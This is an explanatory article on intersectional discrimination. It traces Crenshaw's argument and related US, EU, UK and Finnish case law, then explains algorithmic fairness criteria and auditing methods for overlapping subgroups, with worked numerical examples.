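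### Crenshaw's argument

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which also introduced the term intersectionality. She argues that the district court had in effect defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under these definitions, the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of one of these groups.

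She does not claim that Black women always suffer a unique kind of discrimination. Sometimes they experience the same discrimination as white women, and sometimes the same as Black men. She separates two further possibilities, which people often confuse:

- Double discrimination is the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex.
- Discrimination against Black women as Black women is not the sum of the two. An employer might, for example, hire white women and Black men readily but hold a stereotype that applies only to Black women.

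A simple equation shows the difference. Suppose an employer's rating of an applicant falls by:

penalty = a × (woman) + b × (Black) + c × (woman and Black)

Each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. In pure double discrimination, a and b are positive and c is zero. If the employer penalises only Black women, a and b are zero and c is positive.

GM's hiring before 1970 may have been closer to double discrimination. If an employer reserves some jobs for men and the rest for white people, Black women get none, even though each rule refers to only one ground. The published facts don't show whether GM followed such rules or objected specifically to Black women.

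Crenshaw also discusses cases in which courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman challenged her employer's promotions. The court doubted that she could represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female". She was left with statistics on the very small number of Black women. The court noted that promoting two more Black women would have brought their number among supervisors to the expected level, and declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women proved race discrimination throughout a factory, but the court had not let them represent Black men, so the men received no compensation.

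Crenshaw concedes that her criticisms look inconsistent, since one court treated Black women as too similar to other groups and the others treated them as too different. In response, she compares discrimination to traffic at a road junction, where a car may hit someone from any direction or several cars may hit them at once. A court should therefore look at how the harm occurred, and not require every Black woman's claim to take the same form.

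### How later US courts departed from the ruling

The Fifth Circuit's *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) rejected the district court's approach in *DeGraffenreid*. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions at a public-service agency in Texas. None of the jobs went to a Black woman, and the last went to a Black man. The trial court reasoned that the agency could hardly have discriminated by race, since it had promoted a Black man, or by sex, since women held 16 of its 36 supervisory posts.

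The Fifth Circuit held that the treatment of Black men and white women is "irrelevant" when a plaintiff alleges discrimination against Black women. It gave two main reasons. First, Title VII lists "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the judges read "or" to cover any or all of these grounds. Second, courts had already protected subclasses of women, such as mothers of young children, under a doctrine called "sex plus", and the judges found it "beyond belief" that the law would bar employers from discriminating against married women but let them discriminate against Black women.

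Judge Randall, who wrote the opinion, disagreed with her two colleagues on this point and explained her doubts in a footnote. The sex-plus cases combined sex with a neutral characteristic, such as having children, so they did not settle what counts as evidence when both grounds are protected. She wanted the trial court to work out how plaintiffs would prove such claims and how employers could defend against them.

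Other courts followed the majority. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), a law professor of Vietnamese descent had failed to get a post. The trial court ruled against her partly because the university had favourably considered an Asian man and a white woman. Judge Reinhardt, writing for the appeal court, objected to attempts to "bisect" a person's identity at the intersection of race and gender. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), the Tenth Circuit revived a sex-plus-age claim by casino workers, even though separate statutes cover age and sex discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Older Working Women Protected Against Intersectional Job Bias* (2020), the Tenth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to accept such a claim.

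Courts have accepted combined claims unevenly. *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination* reports that Black men have had almost no success with them, and notes that an employer could defeat a Black man's separate race and sex claims by hiring a Black woman and a white man. Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues found in 2011 that plaintiffs who alleged discrimination on more than one ground were half as likely to win as other plaintiffs. People with weak cases may add grounds in the hope that one will succeed, so this difference does not prove that judges treat combined claims more harshly.

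### Parris and the EU Court of Justice

In 2016 the EU's highest court took a position closer to the district court's in DeGraffenreid. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that paid a pension to a member's surviving spouse or civil partner only if the couple had married or registered before the member turned 60. Parris turned 60 in April 2006 and had lived with his male partner for over 30 years. They registered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009, but Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until January 2011.

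No gay member born before 1951 could have met the condition under Irish law, because all of them turned 60 before 2011. Younger gay members still had time to register a partnership, and heterosexual members of Parris's age had always been free to marry. The rule therefore excluded everyone in a group defined by age and sexual orientation together.

In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (C-443/15), the Court of Justice considered sexual orientation and age separately before considering them together. On sexual orientation, it held that EU law left Ireland free to decide whether to recognise same-sex partnerships, and did not require it to do so retroactively. On age, it relied on the EU's employment equality directive, which allows occupational pension schemes to set age limits for benefits. It then held that discrimination may be based on several grounds, but that combining two grounds creates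 no new category of discrimination when neither establishes discrimination by itself.

A claimant can thus still win by proving discrimination on each of two grounds. But Parris could not combine two disadvantages that the law excused separately, even though together they made the pension impossible for him to obtain. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, had argued that it should consider the combination.

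The comparison with DeGraffenreid has limits. The American court relied on the treatment of white women as evidence that GM had not discriminated by sex. The Court of Justice had no doubt about who lost the pension, but held that the law permitted each reason for the loss.

### Laws that recognise combinations

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 partly changes this. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on a combination of sex and one or more other grounds protected by EU law, such as ethnic origin or age. Under its preamble, courts should be able to consider the combination when they choose a comparator or set compensation. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law.

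The directive applies only to pay, and sex must be one of the grounds. Occupational pensions count as pay in EU law, but Parris relied on age and sexual orientation, so the new definition would not have covered him. The directive also does not require employers to collect data on any ground other than sex. A Black woman who suspects she is underpaid may have the right to make a combined claim but no company statistics to support it.

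Since 2023, Belgium's discrimination laws have distinguished cumulative discrimination, in which several grounds add up but remain separable, from intersectional discrimination, in which the grounds interact and become inseparable. This closely follows Crenshaw's distinction. California amended its civil rights laws in 2024 to state that they protect people against discrimination on any combination of listed characteristics.

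In Britain, Parliament passed a rule against combined discrimination in section 14 of the Equality Act 2010, but the government did not bring it into force. The section covers less favourable treatment because of a combination of two protected characteristics. It would apply only to direct discrimination, and claimants would not have to prove discrimination on each characteristic separately. The government announced its decision in 2011 as part of a plan to reduce the burden on business. In 2025, a later government asked for evidence on how to strengthen protection against combined discrimination.

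### A Finnish credit score

The Finnish case involved an automated decision. In July 2015 a man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and a credit company refused him. It had scored him by sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics on how reliably people in each category repaid their debts, and had not examined his income or assets. Men received fewer points than women, and native speakers of Finnish fewer than native speakers of Swedish.

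Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The company argued that its statistical method was a legitimate way to assess credit risk. In March 2018 the tribunal ruled that other people's payment records could not replace an assessment of the man's own finances. It found direct multiple discrimination, ordered the company to stop the practice and threatened it with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

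A score that simply adds up points can refuse someone even when no single attribute accounts for the refusal. Suppose an applicant receives the following points. (The figures are invented.)

| Attribute | Applicant's points | Points for the best-scoring category |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 20 | 30 |
| First language | 20 | 35 |
| Age | 25 | 35 |
| Place of residence | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 130 |

If the lender requires 90 points, the applicant would pass with a better value for any one attribute. If it requires 100, he would need a better value for at least two. A woman with the same language, age and address would score 90, and a Swedish-speaking man of the same age and address would score 95, so both would fail. Someone who scored badly on only one or two of the four attributes would still get credit, because any two together reduce the score by at most 30 points.

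In the equation for Crenshaw's two kinds of discrimination, this lender's c is zero because the score contains no special penalty for Finnish-speaking men. But the lender converts the score into a yes or no, so only people with several low-scoring attributes are refused. Employers and welfare agencies also use scores with cut-offs. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes the Austrian employment agency's prototype for predicting jobseekers' chances of finding work, and reports that researchers found it discriminated against groups including single mothers.

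At the 100-point threshold, a court that asks only whether a woman would have received the credit would find no sex discrimination, and it would find none based on language, age or residence if it asked the same question about each. But a court that looks at the points can see that the lender deducted 10 because the applicant was a man. This makes an additive score easier to challenge than a human decision, if the claimant can obtain the points table.

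### Whom to compare

A developer who wants to test a model for combined discrimination has to choose a comparison group, and the law offers several.

| Approach | Comparison for a Black woman |
|---|---|
| District court in DeGraffenreid | Women with men, then Black people with white people |
| Jefferies | Black women with people outside that group, including Black men and white women |
| Section 14 of the UK Equality Act | A Black woman with someone who is neither Black nor a woman |

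The choice of comparison group affects the size of the gap. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. The gap is 20 percentage points when Black women are compared with white men, but about 13 points when they are compared with everyone else, because that group includes white women and Black men, who are also selected less often than white men.

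Some researchers would test for an interaction, meaning a disadvantage greater than the sum of those for sex and race. They would find none here, because the 20-point gap equals the 10-point gap for sex plus the 10-point gap for race. Black women still have the lowest rate, so a test for interaction alone would miss what Crenshaw calls double discrimination. Comparing the subgroups directly would detect it.

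Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* that subgroup comparisons reduce intersectionality to a table of demographic categories and ignore the institutions that produce the disadvantage. The GM case partly supports them. A table of layoffs by race and sex shows that Black women lost their jobs, but explaining why a seniority system had this effect also requires knowing the earlier hiring rules. The plaintiffs still needed the table, though, and much of Crenshaw's criticism concerned the court's refusal to consider it.

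### How many people a test needs

The district court in the GM case objected to treating Black women as a separate category. The plaintiffs had enough data. All but one of 155 Black women lost their jobs in a plant that dismissed about a quarter of its workers, and chance could not plausibly explain that difference.

Moore's case shows the more common difficulty, which is small numbers. Suppose 10% of comparable employees get a promotion and no Black woman does. If there are 20 Black women, chance alone would produce this result about 12% of the time. Even if an employer excluded Black women completely, the usual 5% test would not detect it unless there were at least 29 of them. For supervisory jobs that only 2% of employees obtain, the minimum would be 149. Judges can reduce the numbers further by deciding who is comparable. *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination* describes *Long v.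 AT&T Information Systems*, in which the court cut a Black man's salary comparison from 41 employees to 22, then found the sample too small to trust the averages.

Individual claims do not always require statistics. Jefferies complained about particular promotions, so a court could compare her qualifications with those of the person who got the job. In the Finnish case, one refused applicant was enough because the company's rule openly assigned points to protected grounds. A developer can often run a similar check on a model that uses such attributes by changing one or more of them for the same applicant and recording the new decision. This check does not work for proxies, such as the distance from parents in the DUO score.

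### Grounds that are not on the list

Place of residence counted as a ground of discrimination in the Finnish case because Finland's Non-Discrimination Act ends its list of grounds with "other personal characteristics". The Act also covers discrimination on several grounds when one of them is sex, although a separate law covers discrimination based on sex alone.

EU employment law has a closed list of protected grounds. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court of Justice refused to add obesity to it, although obesity can count as a disability if its effects are serious enough. Under a closed list, a claimant treated worse because of their postcode has to link that treatment to a protected ground, for example by showing that it disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin. The American sex-plus doctrine falls between a closed and an open list, because a neutral characteristic such as having young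 children can define the subgroup as long as one protected ground is also involved.

The same audit result can therefore have different legal consequences in different jurisdictions. If a model rejects young men from rural areas unusually often, a Finnish claimant can rely on all three attributes, while an EU employment claim would have to be based on age or sex.

### The fear of endless combinations

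The district court in *DeGraffenreid* warned that recognising Black women as a distinct class would lead to new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington, D.C., accepted *Jefferies* but allowed plaintiffs to combine one protected ground with only one other, because it feared that discrimination law would otherwise become a "many-headed Hydra".

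Section 14 of the UK Act covers seven characteristics, so limiting claims to two at a time allows only 21 combinations. But the limit is arbitrary, as the Finnish applicant's four attributes show, and it would exclude a claim by a disabled Black woman whose employer discriminated against her because of all three.

One better reply to the worry is that courts do not need to approve a list of subgroups in advance, because each claimant brings one combination and has to prove that it made a difference. Adding grounds doesn't make this easier to prove, since a narrower group leaves fewer people to compare statistically. Crenshaw also points out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" usually make a combined claim, because their employer has not disadvantaged white women or Black men. She found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for combining grounds.

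These replies work for courts because a claimant has already identified the combination. An auditor testing a model before anyone has complained must choose which combinations to examine.

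## Algorithms that test many overlapping groups

Suppose an employer has 400 applicants, 100 from each combination of two races and two sexes, and its screening model selects 160 of them.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both races | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

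The selection rate is 40% for each race and each sex, so the model satisfies demographic parity for both attributes. Yet it selects Black men and white women three times as often as Black women and white men. An auditor who tests race and sex separately, as the district court did in the General Motors case, will find no difference.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise without anyone intending it, because separate constraints for race and sex do not prevent it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard methods to real data.

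With four subgroups of 100 people, the developer can add a constraint for each. With ten attributes, there may be too many subgroups to list and too few people in most of them. The main criteria for this case are subgroup fairness, differential fairness and multicalibration, which treat small groups very differently.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues allow a subgroup's selection rate to deviate from the overall rate, but multiply the deviation by the subgroup's size. For every subgroup g:

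P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population. In the example, each subgroup makes up 25% of the applicants, and its rate differs from the overall rate by 20 percentage points. The product of these two figures is 0.05, so the model fails if the limit γ is 0.01. Another version of the criterion compares false positive rates and counts only members whose true outcome is negative.

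The formula includes size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a few people. As a result, smaller groups get weaker protection.

| Subgroup's share of the population | Largest deviation allowed with γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | any |

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this lowers the standard for the groups that fairness rules are often meant to protect. The formula also uses a group's share rather than its number of members. In a dataset of 10 million people, a group of 1% has 100,000 members, enough for a reliable estimate, but the criterion still ignores the group.

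Himmelreich and colleagues also show that the criterion can discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority, and the auditor applies the formula to accuracy. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the model passes with γ = 0.01. If the developer collects more data on the minority until it makes up 20%, and the accuracy figures stay the same, the product is 0.14 and the model fails. More data would probably help improve the model for the minority, but a developer who only wants to pass has a reason not to collect it.

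### The learner and the auditor

Thirty yes-or-no attributes have over a billion combinations, so a computer cannot simply give each one its own constraint. Kearns and colleagues instead treat training as a game between two algorithms:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties.
2. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup.
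4. The two repeat these steps many times.

The final classifier chooses at random among the models from all rounds, as in the constraint method of Agarwal and colleagues. That method needs a list of groups from the start, but here the auditor finds the groups during training.

The hard part is finding them, which Kearns and colleagues prove is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule in some family, without assuming that any rule in the family is perfect. In the weak version, the rule only has to predict better than a coin toss by some margin.

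To see the connection, suppose a model selects half of all people, and selects members of subgroup g more often than others. One can then guess its decisions from the protected attributes alone, by guessing "selected" for members of g and "rejected" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is:

0.5 + 2 × P(g) × (selection rate of g − 0.5)

If Black men and white women together make up half the population, and a model selects all of them and nobody else, then membership in these two groups predicts the model's decisions perfectly. In general, the larger the fairness violation, the better group membership predicts the decisions, so a method that finds good predictors also finds unfair subgroups, and vice versa.

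Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can always solve agnostic learning, even for rules as simple as "woman and over 50 and disabled". No fast auditor can therefore guarantee to find an unfair subgroup whenever one exists. This limit concerns the worst case, and an auditor can still use regression and other ordinary methods, which often do well on problems that are hard in theory. However, an auditor that relies on these methods may miss the worst subgroup without anybody noticing.

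Kearns and colleagues tried their method on data about 1,994 US communities. The model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime from 122 features, and the auditor could use 18 of them, mostly about race, to define subgroups. The results ranged from a model with an error rate of 12% and a violation of 0.025 to one with an error rate of 21% and no violation. A model that always predicted low crime would have been wrong for 30% of communities. The researchers tested the models on the same communities they had trained them on, so the results might not hold for others.

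### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, compare every subgroup with every other and leave out the factor for size. For every pair of subgroups i and j and every possible decision d:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = d | i) ÷ P(D = d | j) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, all subgroups have the same rates. In the opening example, the largest ratio of selection rates is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 and the largest ratio of rejection rates is 80 ÷ 40 = 2. The smallest ε that covers both is ln 3, or 1.10. A US guideline treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

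A model that meets this criterion for all subgroups also meets it for each attribute alone. The selection rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and highest of these. The same is true for men. The ratio between the two averages therefore cannot exceed the largest ratio between subgroups. But a model can meet the criterion for each attribute alone and still fail it for subgroups, as in the opening example, where ε is 0 for both race and sex.

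Differential fairness applies the same standard to small groups as to large ones. Foulds and colleagues imagine a model that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is 1% of the population, the subgroup fairness measure is 0.007, so the model passes at γ = 0.01. Under differential fairness, ε = ln 8 ≈ 2.08, however small the minority is.

The measure still requires an estimate of each group's selection rate. If a model selects none of the ten members of a subgroup, the observed ratio to any other group's selection rate is zero, and no finite ε is large enough. A common remedy is to add a small number, α, to the counts of selected and rejected people. With α = 1, the subgroup's estimated selection rate becomes 1 ÷ 12 = 8.3%, and a 40% rate in another group is 4.8 times as high. With α = 0.1, the estimate is about 1% and the ratio about 41. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues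 (2026) note in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that with many attributes, the choice of α determines the result, which makes the measure uninformative.

Foulds and colleagues want equal outcomes because they attribute many differences in measured merit or risk to unfair social processes, such as poverty and racism. They also assume that potential does not differ much between groups. This assumption is easier to accept for university admissions than for predicting a disease that really is more common in older people.

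### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2017 for models that produce scores. If a model gives people a 30% risk of default, about 30% of them should default within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. Multicalibration does not require equal selection rates. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) sets out the formal definition, in which a tolerance α limits both the permitted error and the share of each group that the check may leave out.

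An algorithm can reach this goal by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone the same score, for example 0.5.
2. Look for a group whose members have a certain score but a clearly different average outcome.
3. Move these members' scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group is left.

Suppose that, among older women with a score of 0.3, 40% default. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.4. Some of these women also live in rural areas, so the change may spoil the calibration for rural residents, and the algorithm has to check every group again.

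This process must end, because each correction reduces the average squared difference between scores and outcomes. The reduction equals the share of people affected multiplied by the square of the change in their scores. If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the average squared difference is 0.25. If each correction affects at least 1% of people and moves their scores by at least 0.1, it removes at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections.

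The calculation needs a minimum size for the groups that the algorithm corrects, because otherwise the algorithm could keep adjusting scores to fit the chance outcomes of a few people. Step 2 also requires searching a huge number of groups, which is again a form of agnostic learning.

A multicalibrated score can still lead to very different selection rates across groups, since it follows the base rates in the data. It also reproduces any errors in the outcome label, such as those Amsterdam's records may have contained.

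### How quickly the data run out

Even an auditor with unlimited computing power needs enough people in each subgroup. The table shows how 10,000 applicants divide into subgroups as the auditor adds attributes.

| Attributes | Subgroups | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Race (7 categories) and sex (2) | 14 | 714 |
| Also age (3 bands) | 42 | 238 |
| Also disability (yes or no) | 84 | 119 |
| Also religion (5 categories) | 420 | 24 |
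| Also sexual orientation (3 categories) | 1,260 | 8 |

Real populations are less evenly spread, so many subgroups would be much smaller than average. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups for a plausible European audit that includes 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities, before adding age.

The usual 95% margin of error for a selection rate r in a subgroup of n people is about:

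1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

If a model selects 20 of 50 people, the selection rate is 40% with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 370 people.

Testing many subgroups also increases the risk of mistaking chance differences for bias. Suppose a model selects each person with a probability of 40%, and an auditor compares 84 subgroups of 50 people. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 34 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed selection rates. Testing each subgroup at the usual 5% level would produce about four false alarms. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these, but a subgroup's selection rate would then have to differ from 40% by about 24 points, instead of 14, to be flagged.

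### Tests that take group size into account

Many audits compare a gap with a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points, whether a group has 10 members or 10,000. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, instead ask whether chance could explain the gap. They compare a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else and use one of two tests:

- If there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the subgroup, they divide the gap by its standard error. A result above 1.96 in either direction counts as a violation.
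- If any of these four counts is lower, they use a Bayesian test. It adds one to each count, generates many sets of rates that fit the data, and calculates the gap in each. If the middle 95% of these gaps do not include zero, the test reports a violation.

The method also shows when a group is too small for an audit to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects 30% of all people, the test finds a disadvantage in a subgroup of 10 only if at least 6 of them are rejected. If the model rejects half of all people, the minimum is 9 of 10. If it rejects 90%, the test can't find a disadvantage in a subgroup of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. The chance that 35 people in a row are rejected is 0.9³⁵ = 2.5%, the limit for one side of a two-sided 5% test. (The minimum of 29 in the promotion example after *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* came from a one-sided test.) Ferrara calls the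 range of sizes below such a minimum the "no-power zone".

Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with a fixed limit of 10 points on the COMPAS data and on Adult, a set of US census records for predicting high incomes. They split each dataset into training and test data in 20 ways. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed limit flagged a gap in about half of the splits, while the new test consistently found no significant gap. In a large Adult subgroup, the fixed limit missed a gap that the new test detected.

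Statistical significance does not measure harm. With 100,000 people in each of two groups, a difference between rates of 40% and 40.5% is significant, but it may not matter much. In a subgroup of 20, a serious disadvantage can easily go undetected. An organisation could then present the lack of a significant difference as proof of fairness, when the audit simply had too little data.

Himmelreich and colleagues address this by shifting the burden of proof. They ask whether the model performs well enough for every group, for example with an accuracy of at least 75%. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below this level, while a "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that every group exceeds it. If a model is right about 40 of 50 people in a group, its true accuracy for that group plausibly lies between 71% and 89%. Because this range includes 75%,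 the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist does not. With the same observed accuracy of 80%, the pessimist would need data on about 170 people in the group to accept it.

The pessimist's test gives a developer a reason to collect more data about small groups. The optimist's test could discourage this, because a developer with little data is hard to prove wrong. But in experiments on 18 standard datasets, both measures tended to improve as the researchers added data about the group that determined the result, because the models also became more accurate.

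A minimum standard also avoids a common objection to criteria that demand equality, which is that they give developers a reason to worsen results for a better-served group. But it would accept a model that is right about 76% of Black women and 99% of white men, if there were enough data to establish both figures.

### Experiments on training fairer models

In 2022 Angelina Wang, Vikram Ramaswamy and Olga Russakovsky compared five fairness algorithms on US census data with several attributes at once. They recommended that developers test a model on all the available attributes, even if they train it with fewer. They also warned against using standard techniques for unbalanced data, such as duplicating or inventing records of rare groups, without considering the ethical implications.

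Later methods try to deal with small subgroups during training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents SAFER, which penalises only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. For example, if the observed gap is 20 points and the plausible range is 6 to 34, the part that counts is 6 points. If the range includes zero, nothing counts. (The training algorithm uses a smooth approximation of this rule.)

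The researchers compared SAFER with a method that penalises every gap between subgroups, however uncertain. They looked for settings that at least halved the statistically certain gaps in true positive rates. The table gives each method's best log loss at such a setting. Log loss measures prediction error and gives the most weight to confident mistakes.

| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on every gap |
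|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health insurance | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The largest improvement was on Adult, where 228 subgroups had an average of 20 people each in the training data. On German credit, the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours SAFER, because the researchers measured fairness with the same kind of statistic that the method reduces.

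On German credit, where almost no gap was statistically certain, the researchers switched off SAFER's rule that ignores uncertain gaps and applied a strong penalty. Correcting noise made the predictions useless, raising log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving everyone a probability of 50%. On COMPAS, removing the same rule had no effect, so SAFER's advantage there must have come from something else, probably from measuring gaps in final decisions rather than in predicted probabilities.

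If a small subgroup suffers a real disadvantage that the data cannot confirm, SAFER does little to correct it. Its creators acknowledge this drawback.

Němeček and colleagues search for the worst subgroup with a mixed-integer solver, a program that can prove it has found the best solution if it has enough time. They train a model, find a subgroup that violates the limit, add a constraint for that subgroup and train again. In tests on 2018 census data from California, one dataset had 12 attributes and 56,008,799 possible subgroups. Across all datasets, no model needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups.

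The solver also found subgroups with larger violations than Kearns and colleagues' auditor did, so that auditor can pass a model that breaks the limit, as the theory suggested. On new data, the violations in Němeček and colleagues' own models were slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

The figure of 47 does not mean the models treated all the other subgroups well. The dataset with 56 million subgroups has 138,554 people. Each person belongs to 4,095 subgroups, one for every set of attributes, so the average subgroup has about ten members. Němeček and colleagues use the size-weighted criterion, usually with a limit of 0.01, and a subgroup with less than 1% of the training data cannot violate that limit whatever the model does.

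*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison of subgroups with a single number, the mutual information between the combined attributes and the decision. It measures how much one can learn about the decision from a person's subgroup, and it is zero only if the two are independent. In the opening example, it is zero for race and sex separately, but 0.086 for the combination. Training minimises prediction error plus a multiple of this number.

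Monnier and colleagues report less bias with a modest loss of accuracy on Adult and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. On Adult, they reduced race, sex and family status to two values each, which leaves eight subgroups. Their measure also weights each subgroup by its size. In CelebA, women without the label "chubby" outnumber women with it by hundreds to one, so the smaller group hardly affects the total.

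### Fair for one grouping, unfair for another

An auditor can divide the same population by sex, region, age or occupation. The philosopher Rush Stewart proved in 2022 that removing certain kinds of bias under one grouping can make it impossible to remove them under another. The result also holds for approximate fairness.

The criteria from the COMPAS dispute show how this can happen. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a loan would repay it, as would 60% of applicants in the north and 40% in the south. In every group, a lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

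| | Would repay | Share of approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 80% |
| Women | 50% | 80% |
| North | 60% | 86% |
| South | 40% | 73% |

The model has equal error rates for men and women, and approved men and women are equally likely to repay. Error rates are also equal across the two regions, but approved applicants in the south are less likely to repay. Because default rates differ between the regions, the lender cannot fix this without making the error rates unequal, unless the model never approves anyone who would default. Any model that does approve some people who would default is therefore unfair by region on at least one of these criteria, even if it is fair by sex on all of them.

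Stewart also shows that a model can satisfy such criteria for each of two groupings separately but violate them for the subgroups formed by combining them. The opening table is an example of this for demographic parity.

The conflict between groupings arises when someone demands equal error rates and equal reliability together, so an organisation that promises both for "all protected groups" has probably promised something impossible. Demographic parity alone does not cause the conflict, since a lender could choose 40% of applicants at random and so select about 40% of every large group. Calibration alone does not cause it either, as the correction algorithm for multicalibration shows.

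### Kong's dilemma

In 2022 the philosopher Youjin Kong criticised the idea that fairness to women of colour is a matter of equal statistics for subgroups. She argues that this view leads to a dilemma. Its supporters can keep splitting groups, from Black women to disabled Black women to disabled Black women over 50, without reaching a natural end. If they stop at some point, their choice of protected groups is arbitrary, and a model can still treat people unfairly within those groups.

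Kong also argues that these methods combine the wrong things. Crenshaw wrote about how racism and sexism work together, whereas the algorithms combine the columns "race" and "sex". Everyone has a value in each column, including people who are not oppressed because of it. In the opening table, every criterion gives the low selection rate of white men the same weight as that of Black women.

Kearns and colleagues mention a case that illustrates the problem. Facebook's rules on hate speech protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes, such as race and sex. Age was not on the list. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the rules therefore protected white men but not Black children.

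Foulds and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism, since they justify equal outcomes by the effects of oppression. But their formula doesn't account for oppression, so it gives the same result for any two groups with the same rates. A developer who wanted to account for it would have to use evidence from outside the dataset to decide which gaps matter more. Kong's argument is a good reason not to treat a low ε as proof of justice, but a weaker reason to stop measuring, because a gap between subgroups is often the first sign that people can investigate.

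### Deciding where to stop

Kearns and colleagues agree that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group "people the model got wrong". They therefore allow a very large number of groups, provided that simple rules can describe them, such as combinations of listed attributes. The amount of data needed for a given precision then depends on the complexity of the rules, not directly on the number of groups. For d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ groups, but the required data grow only in proportion to d.

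This avoids endless splitting, and the stopping point is less arbitrary than Kong suggests because it depends on the amount of data. However, the calculation applies to the size-weighted measure, so it allows larger errors for smaller groups. Someone also still has to choose the attributes. The auditor in the crime experiment could combine 18 features in many ways, but it could not have found a subgroup defined by sex because sex was not one of them.

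Another answer is to borrow information from related groups. An auditor with data on only ten Black women can also use data on Black men and white women. One simple formula is:

estimate = (n × observed rate + k × expected rate) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the size of the subgroup, the expected rate comes from related groups, and k determines how much weight the expected rate gets. If k is 20, the observed rate is 20% and the expected rate is 40%, the estimate is 33% for a subgroup of 10 and 23% for a subgroup of 100. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), by the researchers who proposed differential fairness, uses statistical models to get more accurate estimates than the observed rates.

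Pooling works well if subgroups resemble related groups, but in the opening example they do not. An auditor who looked at race and sex separately would expect a rate of 40% for Black women. With only ten Black women in the data, pooling would produce an estimated gap of 7 points when the real gap is 20. The method is therefore least reliable for discrimination that affects only people with a particular combination of attributes.

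Auditors can also start from what is already known about discrimination. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in the housing market, French people of North African descent in the job market and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Choosing these groups on historical evidence is not arbitrary, and it brings the audit closer to Kong's concern with oppression. But such a list contains only known problems, so it would probably miss groups like the parents in Amsterdam.

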